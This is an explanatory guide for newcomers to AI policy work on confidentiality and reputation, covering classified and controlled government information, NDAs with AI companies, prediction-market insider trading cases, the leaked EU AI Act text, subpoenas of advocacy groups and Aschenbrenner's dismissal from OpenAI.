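# Discretion, confidentiality and reputation in AI policy work: what newcomers are taught

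## What newcomers to AI policy are taught about discretion, and why

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments and companies should build, use and limit artificial intelligence, including the research and persuasion that inform those decisions. People in the field often handle information that isn't public, such as a draft bill, the test results of an unannounced model or an official's private opinion of a proposal. Discretion means judging what to repeat, to whom, and what to keep out of print. Newcomers are people in their first few years in the field, including fellows, junior researchers, new legislative staff and engineers changing career. They learn discretion mostly by word of mouth, usually from a mentor who may or may not be their manager.

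### Where newcomers work

Much of the written guidance for newcomers describes the United States. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and the think tanks and advocacy groups that try to influence them. Few people start in the White House, but many start in Congress, working for one of the 535 members or for a committee. Interns there spend much of their time answering phones, though a strong performer can reach an influential policy role in two or three years, so fairly junior people learn what a member would trade away to pass a bill.

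Federal agencies put laws into effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the one that deals most directly with AI developers. It evaluates American and foreign models and studies how people might misuse them or lose control of them. State governments have smaller staffs and less technical expertise, and 80,000 Hours thinks one capable hire there can have an outsized influence. Think tanks can propose policies but not enact them, so they depend on the trust of officials (anyone who works for a government or legislature) to get an idea to the right person at the right moment.

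In a set of answers for people entering the field, Miles Brundage (2024), then manager of a policy team at OpenAI, describes a trade-off between employers. Companies and governments give their staff a close view of new models and pending decisions, but those staff find it harder to publish because readers may take a paper for the organisation's official position. Universities, think tanks and advocacy groups offer more freedom to publish and criticise but less information, so their researchers have to get the rest from insiders, who choose whom to tell.

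### Why access depends on trust

Some of the most useful evidence on how policy insiders choose whom to consult comes from public health. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* (Haynes, Derrick and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 26 Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about the researchers they consulted. Over four fifths of the civil servants looked for new researchers mainly through their networks, starting with departmental colleagues, and nobody mentioned a formal procedure. The study treats a colleague's recommendation as an informal risk assessment. One adviser said that if an unknown academic called, they would have no way to judge whether to trust the advice.

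A third of the interviewees described relationships that had gone sour. They complained that researchers expected too much of government, patronised officials and failed to keep behind-the-scenes conversations private. Interviewees also kept people who seemed "likely to be trouble" out of insider discussions, for instance those who might attack the government at a press conference.

These officials punished public criticism in the same way as breaches of confidence. They accepted that researchers had a democratic right to criticise, but none responded warmly when the interviewers raised the role of researchers in holding governments to account. A mentor who warns that officials must be able to trust you may therefore mean that you should keep secrets, or that you should avoid criticising them in public, which is not a matter of confidentiality.

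The study is an imperfect guide to AI policy. The interviewees worked on health in two Australian states, influential researchers supplied the starting list of names, and the officials were describing their own behaviour. Haynes and colleagues also did not measure how often people lose access after breaking a confidence. The mechanism does carry over, though. Officials short of time rely on colleagues to vouch for people, so someone who gives one official a bad experience can lose access to several.

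### Four kinds of rule

Mentors often teach discretion as a single instruction not to repeat what you hear. That instruction combines four kinds of rule, which differ in where they come from and how binding they are.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Who can waive it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The government, through its own procedures; the owner of a company secret can end the secrecy by publishing it | Prosecution, fines, a trading ban, loss of a security clearance |
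| Contract | The parties who sign it | The party to whom the signer made the promise | Dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of access |
| Meeting rule | The host, or a speaker who gets agreement before talking | The speaker, for their own remarks; the host, for the rest | No more invitations, and embarrassment for the host |
| Prudential advice | Nobody in particular; mentors pass it on | The newcomer | Lost trust or lost options, and often nothing |

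A legal duty can bind people who never agreed to it. The clearest example is the law on classified information, which governments restrict to people with a clearance and a need to know. A contract binds only those who sign it. In AI policy it is usually an employment agreement or a nondisclosure agreement, which is a promise not to pass on specified information. Companies often ask for a nondisclosure agreement before they grant pre-release access, which lets an outsider use or test a model before the public can. A meeting rule depends on the consent of the people in the room. Under the best-known one, the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Prudential advice is a mentor's judgement about what tends to go wrong, such as a warning against posting photographs from a dinner with legislative staff.

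A newcomer who mistakes advice to be discreet for law may stay silent about things she has every right to publish, while one who mistakes law for etiquette may think an apology will fix a breach. Newcomers can usually tell the two apart by asking who could release them from a rule, since a rule they can waive themselves is advice.

### One release date under all four rules

A newcomer at a think tank might learn the day on which an AI company will release its next model. Even if everyone will know the date within weeks, it is worth money on prediction markets, websites where people buy contracts that pay out if a given event happens. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over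 $13,000. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including some on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. Before the launch of OpenAI's browser, 13 wallets with no earlier activity staked $309,486 on the date. These patterns raise suspicion but don't prove that any particular trader had inside knowledge.

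**Legal duty.** US authorities have begun to treat bets of this kind as fraud. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* describes two sets of parallel criminal and civil cases from 2026:

- In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who allegedly used classified information about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro to turn $33,034 in bets into a gain of about $409,881.
- In May, they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unreleased search rankings.

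These are allegations, and they involve neither newcomers to AI policy nor model releases. Still, National Law Review lists product-release dates among the internal data that could expose an employee to enforcement.

Whether the law covers the newcomer depends on how she learned the date. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* explains the theory behind both prosecutions, which is that a person who obtains material nonpublic information through a position of trust may not use it to trade event contracts for personal benefit. An employee or a tester fits that description. Someone who overheard two strangers on a train fits it much less well and would need a lawyer's advice. The theory is uncertain in places even for insiders. The same analysis notes that classified information may not count as "property" under the wire fraud statute because it has no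 commercial value, though that objection would be harder to raise about a company's launch plans.

These cases concern trading. The other three kinds of rule usually determine whether the newcomer may tell a colleague the date, but if she learned it through a government job, laws on official information may also forbid sharing it.

If a newcomer at a think tank has pre-release access under a nondisclosure agreement, telling a colleague may be a breach even if neither of them places a bet. The company can release her from the agreement, but her manager cannot. If she signed nothing and a friend at the company let the release date slip, she has broken no contract, though the friend probably has. Employers enforce these terms. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee after an investigation found that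 the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI did not publish the person's name or trades, so outsiders cannot check the finding or tell whether the person was junior or senior.

Suppose a newcomer hears a company's launch date from one of its employees at a roundtable under the Chatham House Rule. Read literally, the rule lets her repeat the date as long as she does not attribute it. In practice only the company knows its own launch plans, so repeating the date all but names the speaker's employer. She would do better to ask the speaker first. If he lets her quote him, that releases her only from the Chatham House Rule. If she also signed a nondisclosure agreement that covers the date, she is still bound by it.

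**Prudential advice.** Finally, she may have worked the date out from a public job advertisement and a conference programme. She has no duty to keep it secret and may post her guess. Many mentors would still tell her not to, because readers will assume a leak and may suspect contacts who told her nothing. But inference from public sources is ordinary analysis, and a field that treated every correct guess as an indiscretion would publish too little. Probably the best reason not to post a launch date is that she would gain little from it. That reason would be weak if she had worked out something the public needed to know.

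### What the written advice covers

Written career advice covers reputation more than confidentiality. 80,000 Hours tells readers that in Congress their reputation and relationships often matter more than their title. It warns that a campaign donation, a party registration or membership of a partisan student group can help them with one party and hurt them with the other. It also says that a security clearance can take more than a year, and that illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties can make one harder to get. Its main text gives no procedure for keeping information confidential.

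Washington practitioners who post advice on online forums are more guarded. They urge newcomers to keep a low profile online, because a remark or affiliation that seems harmless now may look worse later, and to use a pseudonym if they blog. They also observe that established people are careful about whom they are seen with.

Brundage, by contrast, calls written output "the currency of AI policy", recommends social media as a way to get noticed and test ideas, and suggests building a personal "brand" outside official work. Christopher Parsons, who works for Ontario's privacy regulator, goes further in advice he wrote in April 2026. He kept a public blog for almost twenty years and says that employers often knew his work before they met him. For people who fear harassment, he suggests a pseudonym that they can reveal selectively.

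The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The forum writers worry chiefly about regrettable posts and about jobs that need a clearance. Parsons recommends sustained analysis of public material, such as a summary of a committee hearing, which reveals no confidences. The employer also matters, and Parsons mentions that his own blog has gone quiet since he joined the regulator. Newcomers who want to work in a think tank have good reason to publish early, while those aiming for a national security post have reason to be more selective about subject and tone, but neither group has much reason to write about private conversations.

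Much of the advice on discretion is not written down. Brundage points out that a lot of policy work carries no author's name and reassures readers that they can describe it when they apply for jobs, but he does not explain how to describe confidential work without disclosing it. Parsons mentions confidentiality only when he recommends using language models, subject to the employer's rules on confidentiality and data loss. The point deserves more space, since a newcomer who pastes a private memo into an outside chatbot may have passed it to a third party. Neither writer discusses whether to tell one's own manager what an official said in confidence, how to refuse a colleague who asks, or what to do after a slip. Newcomers depend on a mentor for advice on these questions.

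### How good the evidence is

Most of this advice is based on personal experience. In *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (2019), Oliver and Cairney reviewed 86 publications that offered advice on engagement between academics and policymakers. Most were blogs, letters and editorials whose writers drew on their own experience, with few evaluations to check it against. The pieces often cited one another, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing, so agreement among many advisers may be one opinion repeated. Oliver and Cairney also explain that so much passes by word of mouth because a policymaking body's rules can be informal, unwritten and hard for an outsider to grasp. One of the more concrete suggestions they collected is to agree on confidentiality with policymakers before the work begins.

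The advice also comes mostly from high-status researchers with easy access and good support, and often does not apply to junior people, according to a summary of the same review by UPEN, a British network of universities that work with policymakers. Advice from people who kept their access cannot show what happened to those who followed the same rules and lost it, or who broke the rules without consequence.

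Public cases have the opposite bias, towards severe penalties and senior people. Van Dyke and Spagnuolo became known because prosecutors charged them. Oliver and Cairney cite David Nutt, a prominent scientist who lost his post as a government adviser for publicly criticising British drug policy, not for leaking. When an official stops answering a junior researcher's emails, nobody records it, and the researcher may never learn why. The public record therefore cannot show how often newcomers are penalised for an indiscretion, or how much of the caution that mentors teach is necessary. Advice about a statute or a contract is easier to trust, because a newcomer can read the document. Prudential advice rests only on the adviser's experience, so it is fair to ask what that experience was.

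## Handling government information

Government information comes with more written rules than anything else a newcomer handles, but those rules cover only part of what officials share. US law protects a classified report even after a newspaper prints it, while a staffer's private opinion of a bill usually has no legal protection. A newcomer therefore has to work out which rules, if any, apply to a piece of information before she decides what to do with it.

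### Sorting information into five classes

She can ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes.

1. **Could it be classified?** Documents carry the words Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, but spoken remarks carry no label. If an official seems to be repeating an intelligence briefing, she should treat the remark as classified until someone with authority tells her otherwise.
2. **Does it carry another control mark?** In the United States this is usually "CUI", for controlled unclassified information.
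3. **Is it a draft, or an account of an internal discussion, that the office has not published?**
4. **Did an official share a personal view, worry or complaint?**
5. **Can she point to a public source for it?** If so, it is already public, and she should cite that source and leave out the official who mentioned it. If not, she should go back to the official and ask.

One document often contains several classes of information, such as a public statistic next to a draft recommendation, so it makes sense to classify each part separately.

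For US federal staff, most of the duties come from three texts. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs classified information. Standard Form 312 (SF-312) is the nondisclosure agreement people sign before they see any. A federal ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.703, limits what executive-branch employees may do with nonpublic information, classified or not.

| Class | Source of the duty | Who may release it | How long it lasts | Penalty |
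|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | The White House order, criminal law, the SF-312 | The official who classified it, a successor or supervisor, or a delegated declassifier | Until declassification, including after the holder leaves government | Loss of clearance, dismissal, prosecution |
| Controlled but unclassified | The law or policy behind each category | The agency that applied the control | Until the agency lifts it | Discipline, and prosecution under some laws |
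| Drafts and deliberations | 5 CFR 2635.703 for executive-branch staff, office rules in Congress, a promise for outsiders | The office that owns the draft | Until the office publishes it | Discipline for staff, lost access for outsiders |
| Personal confidences | A promise, often unspoken | The person who confided | No fixed end | Lost trust |
| Already public | None, unless a cleared person is dealing with leaked classified material | Nobody needs to | Not applicable | None |

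### Classified information

The order defines its three levels by the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A newcomer with a clearance can commit a breach by briefing a cleared colleague who doesn't need the material for work, because the need-to-know test applies to each piece of information.

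People in AI policy are more likely than they were a few years ago to know classified information about a subject that others discuss openly. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is to decide which models cross the threshold. Someone who helps design those tests may know results that outside analysts are publicly guessing at, and can't confirm or correct the guesses.

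Under the White House order, an official who classifies something must set a date or event for declassifying it. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, with longer protection for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The SF-312 binds signers until the government releases them in writing. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official before disclosing it.

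An unauthorised disclosure does not declassify anything. If a newspaper publishes a secret test result, a cleared newcomer still may not discuss it with uncleared friends, because her comments could confirm the report.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Cleared staff who suspect this can challenge the classification through their agency and appeal to an interagency panel, but the information stays classified in the meantime. Separate laws protect some people who report danger.

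The order sets penalties for negligent disclosures as well as deliberate ones. They range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and they apply to contractors and grantees as well as employees. Criminal prosecution is separate and falls mainly under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for most disclosures of national defence information.

An outsider who never signed anything has fewer duties but can still be prosecuted. In 2005 prosecutors charged two staff members of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, with conspiring to pass on defence information they had learned from officials. One of the two was the group's policy director. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. If an official lets slip something that sounds classified, a newcomer should stop the conversation, write nothing down and speak to her employer's lawyer.

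Outsiders have much more freedom with unclassified material. KIOS's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026) describes a Pentagon policy that required news organisations to pledge not to gather even unclassified information without official approval. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the policy on free-speech grounds, and the Pentagon said it would appeal. The ruling protects journalists who ask questions, but employees who answer them still have to follow their agency's rules.

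In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence, international relations and a few other subjects. Members of the intelligence services break the law by disclosing anything about their work without authority, whether or not it does damage. Someone outside government who receives protected information through a leak can also commit an offence by passing it on, if they have reason to know that it is protected and that disclosing it would be damaging. The maximum sentence for these offences is two years in prison. New civil servants often sign a form about the Act, but it applies to them even if they don't.

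### Controlled information, drafts and confidences

Agencies may apply the CUI mark only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection. Of the CUI categories, AI policy staff will probably see company trade secrets most often, because agencies that test models receive confidential data from developers. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. Outsiders who handle controlled information usually do so under a contract or grant, which sets out their duties.

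The EU has a comparable rule in Article 78 of its AI Act. It requires the European Commission, national regulators and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect what they learn in doing so, including trade secrets, source code and the details of investigations. Article 78 has no penalty of its own, so sanctions come from staff rules and national law. It covers enforcement of the Act, so it would not apply to a draft of a future AI law.

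Most drafts and internal discussions carry no marking, but in the US executive branch, 5 CFR 2635.703 forbids employees to use nonpublic information for private gain or to disclose it improperly for someone else's benefit. The regulation also covers fellows on formal detail from a university or nonprofit. If a fellow's former mentor at a think tank asks how a draft rule is coming along, she should say no more than the agency has made public, even if the think tank still pays her salary.

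Personal confidences have almost no legal protection, but repeating them can do the most damage to the person who shared them. A staffer might say that his boss dislikes a bill but will vote for it. Unlike the bill's text, the remark won't become public, so the newcomer has a duty to keep it private even after the vote.

### Prepublication review

People who have had access to classified information may need government approval before they publish, a process called prepublication review. An article on ClearanceJobs, a website for people with clearances, quotes the NSA's rule, which covers anything written or spoken, including internet posts and videos, that refers to what the author learned or worked on at the agency. The rule exempts books on subjects like gardening and cooking. The article's writer, a former security-clearance lawyer, adds that the same rule applies for life to people who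 have held a clearance at other agencies.

Under the Justice Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), staff had to submit work for review only if a nondisclosure agreement expressly required it. The department encouraged everyone else with access to classified information to submit work voluntarily if they thought it might contain any. The SF-312 has no general review requirement, but the agreement for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material with extra access limits, does. A newcomer who leaves government should therefore keep copies of the agreements she signed, or ask the security office for them, and check them before relying on a colleague's memory.

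Skipping a required review can lead to penalties even if the text reveals no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let it take all his profits. For a former fellow who writes unpaid policy papers, delay is more likely than lost earnings. If her agreement requires review, she should submit the paper well before the hearing or vote it is meant to influence.

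### A draft bill marked "please don't forward"

Suppose a staffer on a House committee emails a newcomer at a think tank the draft of a bill on AI testing and adds "please don't forward". The file carries no mark, so it is a nonpublic draft. The newcomer has signed no agreement with the committee, and the executive-branch ethics regulation does not apply to Congress. Her duty to keep the draft private comes from the staffer's request and from any confidentiality terms in her employment contract. That duty ends for this version when the committee publishes it. Earlier versions should still stay private, because they show what the committee gave up.

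**Asking permission.** A newcomer will often want a colleague's opinion on a draft that a government staffer has shared with her. A narrow request is easiest to grant. The staffer can give a one-line answer to "May I show sections 3 and 4 to Ana, who works on testing standards? She won't keep a copy." If the newcomer asks to share the draft with her team, the staffer has to guess how many people that means and may refuse.

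It is harder to decide whether she can show the draft to her manager. "Don't forward" only rules out sending the file, but a staffer who writes it probably expects one reader. She can avoid the problem by telling new contacts that she discusses drafts with her manager unless they object, following Oliver and Cairney's advice to agree on confidentiality before the work begins. If she hasn't done that and her manager asks to see the draft, she should check with the staffer first.

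Summarising a confidential draft can do as much harm as sharing the file. If a newcomer who has seen a committee's draft tells an allied group that the committee wants mandatory tests above a certain cost threshold, the group has learned the most important part of the draft, and its lobbyists may call the committee that afternoon. She may still write about AI testing from public sources, as she would have without the draft. She should leave out any number, phrase or prediction she knows only from the draft, and ask herself whether a reader on the committee would conclude that she had seen it.

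**Storing.** Many organisations sync files to a shared drive automatically, so forty people may be able to see the draft once she saves it. She should keep one copy in a folder only she can open, and not put it into any outside chatbot. She can normally delete it once she has sent her comments, but government employees must follow their agency's record-keeping rules, and anyone whose organisation is involved in a lawsuit should ask its lawyer before deleting anything.

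**Declining.** She may not want the draft. If her organisation is about to publish a critique of the same bill, readers will suspect that she used it. She can reply before opening the attachment: "Thank you, but we have a piece on this coming out next week, so I'd rather wait for the public version." Refusing a colleague who asks for the draft is more awkward, because "I promised not to share it" reveals that she has it. She shouldn't lie about having seen it. She can say "I don't discuss drafts that offices may have sent me", provided she gives the same answer when she has no draft.

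Circulating draft bills privately favours groups that staffers already know, while a small charity may not see a bill until its main terms are settled. The usual defence is that if drafts regularly leaked, staffers would show them to fewer outsiders, or to none, and the committee would hear about errors too late. Both points are probably right. Without breaking the confidence, a newcomer can help by suggesting people for the staffer to consult and by asking when the committee will publish the text.

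### When a newcomer's own messages become public

Newcomers can be so careful to protect officials' words that they forget to protect their own. Freedom-of-information laws let the public request government records, and an email from a think tank to an agency becomes one of the agency's records.

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal executive agencies but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. A message to a Senate office is therefore not covered, but a copy sent to someone at the Commerce Department may be. State laws cover state agencies and usually public universities, so a researcher at a state university may have to hand over emails that a colleague at a private one could withhold. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers government departments, public universities and both Houses of Parliament, though not individual MPs. In the EU, people can request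 documents from the Commission, the Council and the Parliament.

Agencies can withhold some records, including trade secrets and much internal debate. The exemption for internal debate does little to protect what outsiders submit in their own interests. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency could not use that exemption to withhold papers that Native American tribes had submitted to support their own water claims. An official's candid reply to a lobbying email may therefore stay private even if the email itself is released. Journalists covering AI policy use public records laws, for example in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

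Private nonprofits are outside the US act, but they can still be subpoenaed for their files. In a federal lawsuit, lawyers for either side can demand documents from people who are not part of the case, without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the lawyers must then ask a judge to enforce the demand. A promise of confidentiality to a staffer does not override a subpoena, so newcomers shouldn't promise absolute secrecy. They can say instead that they will keep something private unless the law requires them to disclose it.

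Several AI policy groups learned this in 2025. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plans to operate as a for-profit business, and Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its lawyer Nathan Calvin for documents, including those about any role Musk had played in founding Encode. Calvin had joined in 2024, two years after law school, according to a San Francisco Standard report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*.

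Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, received similar legal documents. The group monitors AI companies and had published a long critical report on OpenAI. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that Johnston's roommate texted him one evening in August that a man was at their door with the documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

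OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a way to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that Encode had made itself part of the dispute by siding with Musk, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver papers was normal. Encode's brief goes some way to justifying questions about Musk's money, but much less to justifying a demand for a watchdog's correspondence with lawmakers, which could expose confidences from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

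It is unclear how many documents OpenAI obtained. California enacted SB 53, the AI transparency bill that Encode had backed, in September 2025, so the subpoenas did not stop it. The effect on The Midas Project is better documented. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says that insurers refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena. He also denies that the group ever took money from Musk or spoke to him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that a judge sent Musk's lawsuit to a jury trial set for late April.

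Neither Calvin nor Johnston had broken a confidence. They paid for taking a public position near someone else's lawsuit, which careful handling of drafts could not have prevented. A small group can limit the damage with habits that it sets up before any dispute:

- Keep work messages out of personal accounts, so that a search for one doesn't open the other.
- Write a schedule for deleting old messages, follow it consistently, and suspend it as soon as a subpoena arrives or a lawsuit looks likely. Deleting files after that point can be a crime.
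- Know which lawyer to call, because the time for objecting is short.
- Leave insults and speculation about officials out of email.

Some people move every sensitive conversation to the phone. That is often sensible for people outside government, but government employees have a legal duty to keep records of official business, and newcomers shouldn't press them to avoid that duty.

### The leak of the EU AI Act

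Customs about drafts vary from place to place, as the leak of the EU AI Act shows. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and officials then spent weeks settling the wording. On January 22, 2024, Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor at the news site Euractiv, posted the near-final text online. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, he called the decision "rather unprecedented" and justified it by the huge public interest in the law. His 892-page table set the negotiating positions beside the agreed wording. Shortly afterwards, Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, shared a cleaner 258-page version.

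There was a good case for publishing. National governments had received the text only on Sunday afternoon and were due to discuss it on Wednesday. Bertuzzi reported that their delegates would not have time to analyse all of it, so outside lawyers and researchers could help spot problems. But France was still considering organising a group of countries to block the law, and publication gave every opponent a chance to attack the compromise before governments had approved it.

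The leak seems to have changed little. The Belgian Council presidency officially sent the text to member states on January 26, according to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). All 27 governments endorsed it on February 2, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024). The official version, the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation mainly to EU institutions and national governments. The Danish parliament's EU website nevertheless hosts a copy.

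Neither Bertuzzi's nor Caroli's career visibly suffered. Bertuzzi won an award that year for his work on the Act, and Talking Biz News reported that MLex, a regulatory news service, had hired him as its senior AI correspondent. He left in March 2026 to become chief political correspondent at Euronews (Roush, 2026, *MLex's Bertuzzi departing for Euronews*).

Caroli had more to lose, since she worked for Brando Benifei, one of the two members of parliament who led on the Act. She worked for him for ten years in all, according to Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli*, and then became a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Officials kept dealing with her. CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) announces a public conversation between her and the head of the office that enforces parts of the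 Act. She has since moved back to Brussels, where Bracy, in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*, interviewed her as an expert on the negotiations.

A newcomer shouldn't conclude that leaking drafts is safe in Brussels. Bertuzzi was a journalist, whose job includes publishing documents, and whoever gave him the text took a risk that he did not. Caroli had helped lead the negotiations, and she posted her text after another was already online. It is unclear whether Benifei had approved, and outsiders would not know if anyone had reprimanded her privately. A first-year assistant who posted the same file without asking would not have had Caroli's standing to protect her.

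## Handling information from AI companies

Statutes cover many government secrets, but most company information reaches policy people under a private contract or no written rule at all. So newcomers can try to negotiate the terms of a nondisclosure agreement before they sign it, which they can't do with a law such as the Espionage Act.

### How company information reaches outsiders

Most formal sharing starts with a nondisclosure agreement. A company may send one before a briefing on its safety plans, a visit to its offices or consulting work. A think tank often signs on behalf of its staff, and its employment contracts then extend the duty of confidentiality to newcomers who have never seen the agreement. A newcomer should ask her manager for a copy before the first meeting so that she knows what it covers.

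Besides seeing a model's answers, a tester with pre-release access may learn its name, its release window, the gaps in its safeguards and the fact that it exists. Companies usually treat all of this as confidential, along with the tester's own prompts and notes.

Under an embargo, a company lets someone read a document early in return for a promise not to publish anything about it before a set time. By journalistic custom, both sides have to agree first, so an unrequested email headed "embargoed until Tuesday" doesn't bind the recipient, though one who ignores it probably won't be sent another. Before accepting, a newcomer should ask for the exact hour and time zone, and whether she may show the document to colleagues or call outside experts. If the company forbids outside comment, the first day's coverage will consist mostly of the company's account.

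Finally, information spreads through social contact. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that "the same few people at the parties" were running the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people in AI policy know lab staff as flatmates, former classmates or partners.

### What to read before signing

Five clauses cause most of the trouble for people who write about policy.

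| Clause | What can go wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential information | It covers everything the company says, marked or not | Only material that the company marks, or confirms in writing soon after a conversation |
| Review before publication | The company can delay or veto a paper | Notice instead of approval, a deadline for comments, and redaction of confidential facts only |
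| Duration | It never ends | A fixed term, often two to five years, or the model's release if that comes first |
| Non-disparagement | It bars criticism, even criticism that relies on public facts | Deletion |
| Exceptions | The signer can't answer a subpoena or consult a lawyer without a breach | Exceptions for legal demands, legal advice and reports to regulators |

The definition of confidential information matters most in a confidentiality agreement because the other clauses depend on it. Agreements usually exclude information that is already public or that the signer already knew, lawfully received from someone else or worked out independently. A policy researcher needs the last exclusion because she will keep writing about the same subject. Dated notes of what she knew before the briefing will help her prove that her work was independent.

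A review clause that looks harmless can be very restrictive, depending on how the contract defines confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes a contract between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. Such a contract can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If it also defines every test result as confidential, the company can veto the whole report.

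Companies have fair reasons to see a draft, since outsiders make mistakes and may not recognise a trade secret. But they can check a draft without having the power to block publication. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause serious harm, sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week before publication. METR described this as notice, not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. By then, the companies had already protected their secrets through redactions that METR accepted.

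Non-disparagement clauses do more damage in policy work than confidentiality clauses because they restrict opinions. A researcher who has signed one may be unable to call the company's published safety plan weak. The best-known examples are OpenAI's exit agreements, which tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company.

The agreement's exceptions should also let her say that it exists and who the other party is. The research group Epoch AI accepted a contract that delayed disclosure of OpenAI's funding for its FrontierMath benchmark, and was heavily criticized when the funding became public. Some exceptions apply whatever the contract says. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, for instance, protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

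Large companies will often refuse when a first-year fellow asks for changes to a confidentiality agreement. She can still ask her employer to leave one colleague out of the agreement, so that someone in the office remains free to write about the company. She can also decline the briefing, which is sensible if she expects the material to become public within weeks.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

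*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024) reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers. Aschenbrenner, who was in his early twenties and had spent about a year at the company, worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning. The report did not establish what either man had leaked.

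OpenAI did not explain the dismissals publicly at the time, and others speculated about the reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* raised the possibility of a link to Q*, an internal project that had reached the press. Aschenbrenner's later account contains nothing to support that guess.

He gave his side to Patel that June. In 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, he had spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then used his OpenAI email account to share the document with three outside researchers for comment. It linked to internal slides, but the researchers couldn't open the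 link.

Aschenbrenner says that he and others pressed OpenAI to name the confidential information, and the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the team, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said similar things in public all the time. His reply answers the complaint about the date, but it may not answer the rest of the line. If he had written that OpenAI lacked timelines for its own preparations, readers could not have learned that from the public announcement.

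The dispute also involved an internal memo in which Aschenbrenner had argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key research. He first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department formally warned him for sending it to them. When OpenAI dismissed him months later, he says, staff told him that the earlier warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

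He says OpenAI made two other complaints. It said he had been unforthcoming during the investigation because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to how he had engaged on policy, citing a conversation with someone at a think tank and a direct message to a friend in the field. In both he had argued that AGI would become a government project.

Three points remain in dispute:

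- **Whether the document was confidential.** Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI alleged that it contained sensitive information and that Aschenbrenner denies this. Neither side has published it.
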